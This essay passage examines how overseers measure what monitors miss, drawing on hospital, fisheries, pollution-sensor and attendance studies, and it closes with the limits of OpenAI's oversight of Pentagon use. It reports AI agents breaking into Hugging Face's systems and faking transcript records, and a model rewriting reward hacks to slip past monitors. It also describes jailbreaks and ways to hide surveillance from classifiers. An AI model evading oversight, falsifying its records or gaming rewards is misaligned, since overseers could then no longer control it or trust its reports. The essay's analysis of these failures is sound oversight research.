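A large collection of caught offenders may still be a poor guide to the ones who escaped. The espionage group used 30 of the techniques in security analysts' standard catalogue. The median account in the study used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because its software chained the techniques together with little human help. Monitors that ranked accounts by the number of techniques used would have placed the group alongside much less dangerous users, and Anthropic has changed its detectors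 as a result.

### Planting violations to see who notices

An overseer can estimate how often monitors catch violations by adding a known number of harmless imitations, called *planted test cases*, and counting how many the monitors find. If they catch 90 of 100, the catch rate for cases of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. If they catch all 100, the rule of thumb for clean samples applies again, and they could still be missing up to about 3% of such cases.

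Reviewers could instead search the unflagged records for the monitor's mistakes, but they would find far too few to tell which kinds of violation it handles badly. In the 300-unit example, the monitor misses six violations a day in almost 600,000 unflagged interactions. After reading the day's 654 flags, the reviewers have time for 1,346 other records. At that rate, they would find about five missed violations in a year.

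Where the tester plants the case determines what the test measures. A fake record placed directly in the log tests only whether the monitor and reviewers recognise it. If a tester in a branch office sends the request through an ordinary work account, the test also shows whether the log captures it. The tester can then follow the case to see whether a reviewer reports it and whether a manager acts on the report. This is an inexpensive way to discover problems such as a report sitting unread for three weeks.

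Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert, as bursts of frequent targets did in the visual search experiments. The benefit would probably fade if reviewers learned to recognize planted cases by some detail, such as an account with no history.

The catch rate measured on planted violations applies to real ones only if the two are similar. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the planted violations and 54 real ones a day. The overseer would estimate that 60 real violations occur each day. If real offenders are more careful than the testers and the monitor catches only 30% of their violations, the true number is 180. People who helped build the monitor make poor testers because they tend to write violations they already had in mind when they built it.

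Planted cases can't reveal a kind of misuse that nobody has imagined, or activity on a personal phone that no log covers. They are also hard to make for misuse that shows up only when accounts are compared. To test whether a company can detect a network like the fake dating apps, the tester would have to run many linked accounts for days and make them look unrelated.

Tests with artificial data can also fail to measure what an overseer needs. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio sorted them into the right broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe ordinary use. Sorting is much harder when people try to hide misuse by making a conversation look as if it belongs in another category.

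### When one AI model judges another

An AI model used as a monitor may make the same mistake every time, but the calculations above assume that its mistakes are random. It may favour answers written in its own style, or mistake confident writing for sound work. If the monitor and the system it watches come from the same developer, they may also share blind spots from similar training, so the monitor could miss the system's errors.

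This can make a check look better than it is. To test Anthropic's classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had one of Anthropic's own models rate how concerning each conversation was and treated its ratings as correct. The classifiers and the model agreed fairly well across groups of conversations, with a correlation of 0.71. Disagreements pointed to possible errors, but any kind of harm that both missed would have counted as agreement.

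Vadlamani and colleagues ask "who audits the auditor?" when one AI model checks another. They recommend treating an audit as a statistical estimate, with its uncertainty, of how often a system breaks a stated rule. For an automated monitor, this means measuring its errors against judgements it did not influence. People could label a random sample of records without seeing the monitor's verdict, and testers could plant cases written without its help. A second monitor from another developer may catch some of what the first misses, though models trained on much of the same public text are unlikely to be fully independent.

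Human reviewers have biases too, but ten reviewers are unlikely to share all of them. If an organisation uses one automated monitor for 300 units, it will miss the same kinds of misuse in every unit, and collecting more logs won't correct this.

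## Do people on site or instruments catch more?

In the 300-unit example, embedded monitors and central reviewers differ only in where they sit and what they read. In practice, staff also change their behaviour when someone is watching, and records often depend on people who would rather not fill them in. Hospitals, fishing fleets and public agencies have long used both human observers and instruments such as cameras and sensors. Several studies compare the two, or compare one of them with no monitoring.

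### Hand-washing with an auditor in sight

Hospitals often send auditors onto wards to count how often staff clean their hands when the rules require it. Staff can usually see the auditor, and people tend to behave better when they know they are being watched, which researchers call the *Hawthorne effect*. To measure it, researchers need a second count that continues after the auditor leaves.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) used an electronic system in two units of a teaching hospital to record every use of soap and alcohol rub for eight months and track where the auditors went. Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same time. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so the increase began with the arrival. The whole increase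 was in the hallways where the auditor was visible, and use inside patients' rooms didn't change significantly. The system didn't detect whether staff needed to clean their hands, so the study can't show how often they failed to clean them when they needed to.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, tried to estimate that share in a German intensive-care unit. A trained student openly watched ten morning sessions and found that staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions that called for it. Rahe and colleagues compared the dispensers' counts on days with and without the student and estimated that the usual figure was about 53%. This estimate is rough, since the averages they report, 3.9 dispenser uses per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 without, imply a usual figure nearer 47%.

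Dispenser use fell back to its old level as soon as each session ended, so observation had no lasting effect. A hygiene specialist well known to the staff had recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years. Observers with more authority apparently saw less typical behaviour. The study covered one unit for six weeks, but Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, also found that the effect on inpatient wards was brief and varied with where the auditor stood.

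Auditors can count well and still overestimate usual compliance. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a São Paulo intensive-care unit where a person and an infrared system monitored the same two rooms. In one phase their results were fairly close, with the person recording 64.7% compliance and the system 70.6%. When the system ran around the clock without a person there, it recorded 40.3%. An overseer relying on the person's figure would have thought that staff failed on 35% of occasions, when they usually failed on about 60%. The person's estimate came from 484 occasions and the system's from 26,421.

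An embedded monitor in an office that uses AI could have the same effect. Suppose staff in one unit cut their violations from 20 a day to five while the monitor is there. If the monitor reads 200 of the day's 2,000 interactions, the chance of seeing at least one violation falls from 88% to 41%. The monitor prevents 15 violations a day but is likely to report that the unit is cleaner than it is. The hospital studies suggest that those violations will return once the monitor leaves. With ten monitors, the effect never reaches the other 290 units.

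### Fishing crews and their logbooks

Cameras can produce a similar effect at every site at once, and the best evidence of this comes from fisheries. Crews must record what they catch, what they throw back and any protected animals they hook or net. They have an incentive to leave things out, because reporting a dead albatross can lead to tighter rules. Skippers also tend to report fewer discarded fish when no human observer is on board.

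Australia required cameras on many boats in two of its fisheries from July 2015. Analysts on shore aim to compare 10% of each boat's hauls with its logbook, and crews receive feedback on the results. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compared logbooks from the first two years with cameras with those from the six years before.

| What crews reported | Before cameras | With cameras |
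|---|---|---|
| Tuna and billfish boats, per 1,000 hooks | | |
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species thrown back | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| Gillnet boats, per 1,000 metres of net | | |
| Dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |
| Seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |

The row for fish kept serves as a check because someone on shore already verified those fish when the boat landed, so crews had little chance to misreport them. That figure hardly changed. Reports of discards and protected animals increased, although reports of seabirds and sharks on the gillnet boats didn't change significantly. The authority had previously relied on human observers at sea to check these reports, and cameras let it monitor more of the fishing. Emery and colleagues can't rule out that more animals happened to be near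 the boats in those years, and they had no comparison group of boats without cameras. They included only boats that fished in all eight years, 28 of the 66 in one fishery and 16 of the 59 in the other.

Crews don't know which hauls an analyst will check. If a crew leaves a seabird out of the record on ten hauls and analysts pick 10% of hauls at random, they have about a 65% chance of checking at least one of the ten. That may be enough to make honest reporting the sensible choice, even though 90% of the footage goes unwatched. Copying this for AI systems with people alone would be expensive. The organisation in the 300-unit example would need 300 reviewers to read 10% of its 600,000 daily interactions.

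A pilot in Palau produced the opposite result. Gilman, Schneiter and colleagues (2018) found that cameras on longline boats recorded about ten times the catch rate in the crews' logbooks, and about twice as many species. Yet the logbooks from boats with cameras were no more complete than those from boats without. Emery and colleagues point out that Palau had no established system for auditing logbooks and giving feedback, although crews could in theory have faced penalties. Feedback is the most plausible explanation for the different results, but this comparison can't prove it because the two fleets differ in many other ways.

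Small longline boats in one New Zealand fishery have fished with a human observer aboard, with only a camera, and with neither. Black petrels, a threatened seabird, sometimes drown on their hooks. *Comparing results of black petrel capture interactions with bottom longlines*, a report for Fisheries New Zealand (2023), found that crews' own reports roughly matched statistical estimates of the true number when an observer was aboard, and also when there was only a camera and nobody had reviewed the footage. When there was neither, crews reported fewer birds than estimated.

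This suggests that a camera can improve honesty about as much as a person can, at least while crews believe that someone might look at the footage. Crews on unmonitored boats may have left out fewer birds than it seems, however, because the report also found that the estimates were probably too high. In a separate trial on bottom-longline boats, Fisheries New Zealand found that crews reported 1.6 times as many seabird captures with cameras on board when it looked only at boats in the pilot, and 2.2 times as many when it included the whole fleet. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because boats that receive cameras may differ from those that don't.

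Figures from New Zealand's national rollout are larger still. By April 2024, with cameras on 127 boats, reported dolphin captures had risen nearly sevenfold compared with the period from 2018, and albatross captures had more than tripled. Reported discards had risen by 46%, according to RNZ (2024). Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024) specifies that these numbers came from the crews' reports, not from the footage. A year later the increase for dolphins was still sixfold, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*. The effect hasn't faded as quickly as it does when a hospital auditor leaves, but the cameras stay on the boats. These are simple before-and-after figures for rare events, and a few bad hauls could change them considerably.

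The Australian case also shows that cameras can't replace people for collecting physical samples. The fisheries authority withdrew human observers from both fisheries when the cameras arrived, partly because observers were expensive. In September 2017, it put them back on the gillnet boats, mainly to collect the biological material that scientists use to work out the age of fish.

### Air pollution readings in China

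Fishing crews still write the logbook when there is a camera on board. In Chinese cities, people used to report air pollution, but the government replaced them with sensors that sent in readings automatically. Local officials had reason to prefer low numbers because their superiors judged them partly on air quality.

Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 comparisons of reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) just before and just after the switches. Switching would not change the air itself, so a sudden jump must come from the measuring and reporting. Reported pollution rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had been about 26% too low.

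The design is strong because hundreds of unrelated events would have had to fall on the right dates to produce the same result. But it can't separate deliberate falsification from poor equipment or careless work, since automation changed all of these together. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests that residents learned from the new figures and had been protecting themselves too little.

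Automatic sensors gave officials a new reason to tamper with the air being measured instead of the reported figures. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton into the intakes of monitoring stations, and a court jailed several of them in 2017. The following year, a court jailed 16 people, including the former environment chief of the city of Linfen, for repeatedly tampering with its stations by methods that included blocking the intakes and spraying water nearby. A hash chain over the readings would have passed every check, because the sensors correctly recorded filtered air, but anyone who inspected the intake could have seen the cotton.

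These cases show that tampering is possible, but not how common it is. Greenstone and colleagues found a lasting increase in reported pollution, so tampering evidently didn't cancel out the gain from automation across the cities they studied.

### Nurses, teachers and police officers

Officials can also make an instrument's readings irrelevant without tampering with it. Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, describe a trial in Rajasthan, India, where government nurses were often absent from village health centres. Seva Mandir, a non-profit organisation, gave nurses in randomly chosen centres a locked machine that stamped the date and time. Each nurse had to stamp a register on the wall three times on each monitored day. A nurse absent on more than half of those days in a month would lose pay for every absence that month. If this happened in a second month,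 she would face suspension.

The main trial covered single-nurse centres, 33 with machines and 39 without. Field officers made unannounced visits and took dated photographs to find out who was there.

| Period | Nurses present on monitored days, with machines | Nurses present on the same days, without machines |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

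The early difference is based on few visits, because checks in the comparison centres began only in September 2006. The later collapse is clearer, and the stamped registers show how it happened. As nurses came to work less, the extra days they missed were recorded as machine failures or as "exempt days", which local health officials could approve for meetings or field work, so recorded absences didn't increase. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp, and Seva Mandir couldn't give her a new one if she wasn't at the centre to receive it.

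Banerjee and colleagues checked whether more official duties explained the nurses' absences. The number of meetings hadn't increased, but the registers listed more surveys and immunisation work, which nobody could verify. The health officials faced pressure from the nurses, and excusing absences was less embarrassing than cancelling a scheme that required nurses to attend half the time. An overseer with only the registers would have seen nurses with many duties and unreliable equipment. The unannounced visits revealed the absences, but by then nobody with authority over the nurses wanted to act on them.

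Seva Mandir had earlier run a similar scheme in its village schools, where 44% of teachers were absent at the start. Each teacher in 57 randomly chosen schools received a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the beginning and end of every day. The teacher's pay depended on the number of days with valid photographs. Banerjee and colleagues report that the economists Esther Duflo and Rema Hanna found the scheme halved absence and raised test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. Attendance was again measured through unannounced visits.

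The instruments in the two schemes were about equally crude. Seva Mandir employed the teachers and could base their pay directly on the photographs, whereas the nurses' pay depended on officials who could excuse them. But Seva Mandir introduced the cameras and the new pay rule together, so the basic comparison can't show what cameras alone would have done. The teachers and nurses also had different employers and kinds of contract. Even so, a failure of recording is unlikely to explain the outcome of the nurse trial, because the same machines had worked for several months.

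*Deal with the Devil* (2014) reports similar reluctance in Indian primary health centres that monitored staff attendance. Officials hesitated to enforce contracts because they feared discord and vacancies. They expected doctors to be present about half the time and did not consider attendance when ranking staff. Doctors also thought the system undermined their authority. The officials may have been reasonable, since a doctor who is often absent might be better than an empty post. An overseer who plans to record every breach of an AI policy should ask in advance whether managers would discipline a valuable employee for a breach.

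A large trial of police body cameras gives another reason not to expect too much of instruments. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, to work with or without cameras. They found no detectable difference in recorded use of force or in complaints from the public. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, and many bystanders carry phones, so both groups may have felt watched. Officers also report their own use of force, so if cameras made them use slightly less force but report it slightly more honestly, the two changes could cancel out in the records. Because the assignment was random, the trial shows that handing out cameras had no large visible effect in Washington, though this doesn't rule out smaller or hidden effects.

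### OpenAI's monitors and its employees

The nearest comparison for AI is OpenAI's assessment of its own monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2026 that the automated monitors on its internal agents outperform *employee escalations*, the reports staff make when they notice an agent doing something wrong. Charnock and colleagues cite this as one of the claims an embedded evaluator could check. They give no figures and don't say whether the monitors found more incidents, found them sooner or raised fewer false alarms.

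The result is plausible whichever of these OpenAI meant. A monitor reads every record it receives, while an engineer notices an agent's mistake only if it affects their work. But the comparison is limited because the employees were doing their own jobs, and nobody had assigned them to watch the agents. They were more like a fishing crew filling in its own logbook than a human observer on the boat. An embedded human monitor with training, time and no stake in the project might or might not do better.

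A higher count doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated monitors find 40 incidents in a month and employees report ten, of which four are the same. The monitors found four times as many, but they caught only four of the ten that employees noticed. If the two methods are independent, that implies a catch rate of 40% and a total of about 100 incidents:

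estimated total = (found by monitors × found by employees) / found by both = (40 × 10) / 4 = 100

Together the two methods found 46 incidents, so both missed about 54 of the estimated 100. That estimate assumes the methods are independent, which is unlikely. If some incidents are so obvious that everyone spots them, the overlap is larger than it would be for independent methods, and the true total is higher than 100. A company that publishes only which method found more leaves out the overlap, which is the figure an outsider most needs.

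Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but OpenAI's monitoring has already had one serious gap. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors that read agents' written reasoning weren't running on that evaluation. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to more training and evaluation runs. A comparison of people and instruments based on monitored traffic or on traffic volume would have missed this incident.

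AI agents can also tamper with their records, as the officials in Xi'an did with their sensors. During the same incident, agents learned to fake the commands and results in their transcripts. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found such techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

Anthropic tested a milder version of this problem on the monitors it uses during training. The monitors reliably detected about 90% of known *reward hacks*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the way its work is scored. Anthropic then let the model read the monitors' reasoning and repeatedly rewrite the hacks they had caught. About 40% of these hacks fell below Anthropic's severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, since an agent wouldn't normally see that reasoning. Still, a monitor's measured catch rate may not hold for long once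 someone tries to evade it.

An instrument's catch rate also depends on what it can read. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%. An overseer comparing people with logs would therefore get quite different results depending on whether the logs include that reasoning.

### How far the results carry over to AI

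The findings about staff probably carry over best. An office worker who knows that a monitor is at the next desk has the same reasons to behave well as a nurse in a hospital hallway, and can just as easily stop when the monitor goes home. An AI agent can't see the monitor, but its behaviour could still change if something in its instructions suggests a test, whether or not anyone is on site.

People and instruments are less likely to agree about AI agents as closely as they did in São Paulo. It is clear whether a nurse has used a dispenser, and a seabird on a hook is fairly easy to identify on video, but whether an agent exceeded its task may depend on what a manager said that morning. Instruments will therefore probably be better than people at counting simple events, such as emails sent without approval, and worse at judging actions whose meaning depends on the surrounding work.

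In the successful cases, the people being monitored also had little control over the instrument. Analysts on shore reviewed the Australian footage, and Seva Mandir used the photographs to set pay. A unit that runs an AI model on its own machines and edits its own logs can mislead an overseer much more easily, so the gains from cameras and sensors may not carry over to it.

None of these studies randomly assigns embedded monitors to some AI deployments and reviewed logs to others. The 300-unit organisation could run such a trial by randomly dividing its units into four groups of 75: one with monitors, one with reviewed logs, one with both and one with neither. It would need more than ten monitors. With only three offending units, each group would contain fewer than one on average, so the organisation couldn't learn much by counting real violations. Planted test cases would show which method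 detects more. To find out whether either method changes how staff behave, the organisation would also need a record that runs in all 300 units and that nobody opens until the trial ends, like the dispensers that kept counting after the auditor had left the ward.

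## Can an AI company's engineers see how a military customer uses its model?

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The company said it would both run its own classifiers on the system and send its own engineers to work with the users. The units here are military commands and offices, and OpenAI is the overseer, which wants to know whether its customer respects the limits in the contract.

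### What Anthropic knew about its own model

OpenAI's promises followed a dispute between the department and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only such model on the department's classified systems. It got there through Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps the military analyse data and identify targets. Anthropic barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a January 2026 strategy memorandum directed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts within 180 days.

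That same month, US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Anthropic called the question routine. Michael took it as a sign that the software might fail or refuse during the next operation.

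If Michael's account is right, Anthropic had to ask another company whether its own model had been used in a famous raid. Michael also said that Anthropic had been more aggressive than other AI companies in providing forward-deployed engineers to win large customers. That implies Anthropic had such engineers at the department, but not that any of them worked near this operation.

People familiar with the negotiations disagreed about how much Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's operations. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, one unnamed source doubted that the company could see enough to be comfortable with every use of Claude. Another said that Anthropic did have visibility and was confident the department followed its policies.

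The talks collapsed at the end of February, and the department declared Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets it keep a company's products out of military contracts. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its technology. This is hard to reconcile with the second source's confidence, unless that confidence came from what Palantir or the department told the company.

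Anthropic also had a legal reason to stress how little it could do, because the government was accusing it of being able to manipulate the model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could do so after deployment. That supports Anthropic's account of its limited control but doesn't settle what it could see. A more direct indication is that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

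### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. It published details the next day and added wording on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets three red lines, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The full contract isn't public, so the table separates what OpenAI's announcement and the released contract papers establish from what they leave open.

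| Safeguard | What the documents establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | OpenAI supplies the model through the cloud and not on edge devices (machines in the field, such as drones) | Who hosts the classified cloud and which OpenAI staff can enter it |
| Classifiers | OpenAI runs and updates them and keeps "full discretion" over its safety software | Whether its staff may read or keep what the classifiers flag |
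| Contract terms | The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and weapons | Which term prevails if a safeguard blocks a lawful use |
| Engineers | Cleared forward-deployed engineers help the government and may work at combatant commands | How many there are, and whether monitoring is part of their job |
| Safety researchers | Cleared researchers are "in the loop" and help improve the system over time | Whether they review actual use or mainly advise the engineers |
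| Remedy | OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke it | The exact right to terminate, and any milder remedy |

The detail about combatant commands comes from a contract amendment that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which could answer several of these questions, but the government blacked out all of it. Biddle found no such section in the papers released for Google or xAI, but the government hadn't yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

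A monitor judges what counts as a breach by the contract terms. The February wording barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that US agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that letting AI analyse enough of this data could amount to mass surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

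The March wording largely addressed this objection. It prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including through purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), couldn't use its services without a new agreement.

But the new wording bars only *intentional* domestic surveillance. A monitor who found Americans' records in a military dataset would also have to find out whether anyone meant to watch them. Rozenshtein, a critic quoted in The Intercept (2026), suggested that OpenAI and the department might understand the contract differently. The agreement also doesn't prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, as Rosen notes, so an engineer who saw such surveillance would have no breach of the red lines to report.

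### Eight companies on the classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements to use AI from seven companies on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection AI. It said the tools were for "lawful operational use" (Valinsky, 2026, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*). It later added Oracle (Financial Express, *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*).

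By September, about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. Michael said Maven users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok and liked them (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, although a California court had struck down a parallel designation in August. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

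OpenAI restated its three red lines in July, but its safeguards don't cover competitors' models. Nvidia and Reflection AI offer or plan open models, which a customer can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The department could also run such models on its own machines, where the developer couldn't see how they were used.

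Even for models in the cloud, the department was still working out what suppliers should be able to see. In late October, Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* says the study's questions include how suppliers could access customer data. OpenAI may already have such access under its own contract, but the study suggests the department had no settled method for suppliers in general.

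### What an engineer would see

An engineer who helps build a system can learn things that a classifier can't detect. If a command wants to connect the model to a database of phone locations, the engineer has to know what the database contains and what the users hope to get from it, and can ask why it includes phones in the United States. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, which is otherwise scathing about the agreement, accepts that the engineers arguably give OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic would have had.

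Engineers can probably see only the projects they help with. The most sensitive work is often *compartmented*, meaning each project has its own list of approved people, so a security clearance alone doesn't give an engineer access. An engineer could spend a year at one command without learning how another command, or another project in the same building, uses the same model. This is an inference from how classified work is generally organised, since OpenAI hasn't described its engineers' access in detail.

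Military staff also build AI tools themselves. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that embeds with units to build them. At Fort Campbell, Kentucky, its members built an agent that cut a cyber task for the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. If a unit can get help from the military's own specialists, it has less need to show a company's engineer what it is doing.

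OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of engineers. The department said in May that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, but that platform is for unclassified work, and ChatGPT became available for such work only on 31 August, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The figure therefore shows how large the military's use of AI could become, but not how many people use OpenAI's models on secret networks.

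In an invented example, OpenAI has 50 engineers who each know the work of 40 users, and 20,000 people use its models on classified networks. The engineers would know the work of 2,000 users, or 10%. If classified use grew to 1.3 million people, the same engineers would know the work of about 0.15%.

Engineers would probably see an even smaller share of misconduct, because they go to projects that want their help, and a team that knew it was breaking the contract would have good reason not to ask. They are more likely to catch a team that doesn't realise it is breaking the contract, or a project that changes purpose after they have joined it.

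### Whom an engineer could tell

An engineer who recognised a breach couldn't simply email OpenAI's head office, because US secrecy rules let people with clearances share classified information only with others who hold the right clearance and need the information for their work. Disclosing it to anyone else can be a crime. If the breach happened in a compartmented project, even the cleared safety researchers, who are the obvious people to tell, might not be on the project's access list.

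The report would then have to reach someone who can act for the company. An executive without the right clearance might learn that an engineer was worried, but not what the system had done or to whom. The executive would find it hard to decide on that basis whether to end a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having a few senior people cleared for every project that uses its models, if the department agreed. The published terms don't make clear whether it has done so.

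The engineer could also go to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog whose staff have security clearances. Inspectors general mainly look into lawbreaking, waste and abuse, so they would have a clear reason to investigate illegal surveillance, but perhaps less reason to pursue a lawful use that broke only OpenAI's terms.

Secrecy also makes resignations less useful as a warning to the public. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March and said publicly that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". She could explain her reasons because the policy she objected to was public. An engineer who quit over a classified operation couldn't describe it, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether the reason was a serious breach or an ordinary disagreement at work.

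Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, acknowledges in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that secrecy could make abuse much harder to detect. He notes that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden, who leaked its documents in 2013. Barak suggests that companies at least be public about how they track such risks. For example, OpenAI could publish how many concerns its engineers had raised and how many it had resolved, if the department allowed even that.

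### Whom the engineers work for

OpenAI says its engineers help the government, and the contract amendment has them helping staff set up and use the system. The published terms don't make them inspectors. Like other embedded monitors, they are at risk of capture. The risk is greater here because OpenAI's income from the contract depends on keeping the department satisfied and because, in wartime, a delay could lead to the deaths of people the engineers know.

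Asking how a customer uses the model can cause trouble. The inquiry to Palantir about the Maduro raid helped turn the department against Anthropic. Officials told Axios that the military could not workably argue with the company over individual uses, before or after they happened. An OpenAI engineer who remembers that episode may hesitate to ask what a dataset is for.

The cleared safety researchers may be better placed to ask, because their job is to look for problems. But they work for the same company, OpenAI, which has hired former senior officials from the customer. Caroline Zier, its head of national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary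 of the Army, as a senior counsellor (Mint's *Why Sam Altman Needs An Ex-US Army Secretary At OpenAI* describes the role). Former officials know where misuse might go unnoticed and whom to call about it, but they may also be more willing than an outsider to accept the department's explanation.

### What the classifiers could notice

If every request to the model passes through OpenAI's safety software, the company's classifiers can check work without an invitation from a military command, even when no engineer knows about the work. OpenAI says that this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

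That is a strong claim for software that may receive only part of the work. An analyst might give the model lists of phone numbers from two places and ask which phones were at both. The request looks the same whether the phones belong to enemy soldiers or to people at a protest in Chicago, especially if the analyst has replaced the numbers with codes. The analyst may also do the sensitive part in other software and give the model only a harmless-looking table to summarise.

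Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company, describes the same difficulty in military logistics. An AI system could combine maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans to predict which units will have trouble fighting, even though no single document contains that assessment. A classifier that checked each document separately would find nothing unusual.

Barak's essay gives a similar example. If AI agents replaced the staff of the US tax agency, its leaders could order audits of their political opponents. Each agent might do its audit properly and have no way to know why someone had chosen that taxpayer. Human staff hear the news and talk to one another, so they have a better chance of noticing the pattern.

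Barak is nonetheless optimistic about detecting *mass* surveillance. He argues that a safeguard doesn't need to be perfect, because surveillance on that scale involves so much activity. A calculation with invented numbers partly supports him. If an agency sent the model one request about each of 100,000 Americans and the classifiers flagged only one such request in 10,000, they would produce ten flags on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%.

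But if the real requests look like routine data analysis, the classifiers will flag ordinary requests just as often. Ten million ordinary requests would then produce 1,000 false alarms, and reviewers might well dismiss the ten real flags too. People who replied to Barak online raised this objection, and some considered it a bigger problem than *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

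Scale helps more if OpenAI can group related requests, as Anthropic's Clio does, because a hundred thousand similar questions about different people form a pattern. But to group them, OpenAI would need to keep some record of earlier requests, and it is unclear whether the contract allows that or requires zero data retention. Biddle reports that all four companies' 2025 contracts provide for a two-way exchange of data with the department, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI receives records of classified use.

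Some mass surveillance would also need very few requests. An analyst could have the model write a program that matches a list of voters to location data, and run the program on millions of people without using the model again. Barak's argument works better for tasks where the model itself has to read each person's messages or posts. AI has probably changed surveillance most in these tasks, because governments previously needed huge staffs to do them.

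OpenAI usually tries to catch criminals such as fraudsters, whose accounts it can ban without asking anyone, but military users are authorised customers who may be following orders. Transformer adds that the Pentagon could probably jailbreak OpenAI's safeguards easily, since researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. Jailbreaking would be more deliberate than sending an innocent-looking request, though, and might leave clearer evidence if OpenAI could read the records.

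### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but that it doesn't expect this to happen. Ending the whole agreement would be a drastic response to one office's misuse, and such a harsh penalty would give commands more reason to hide mistakes.

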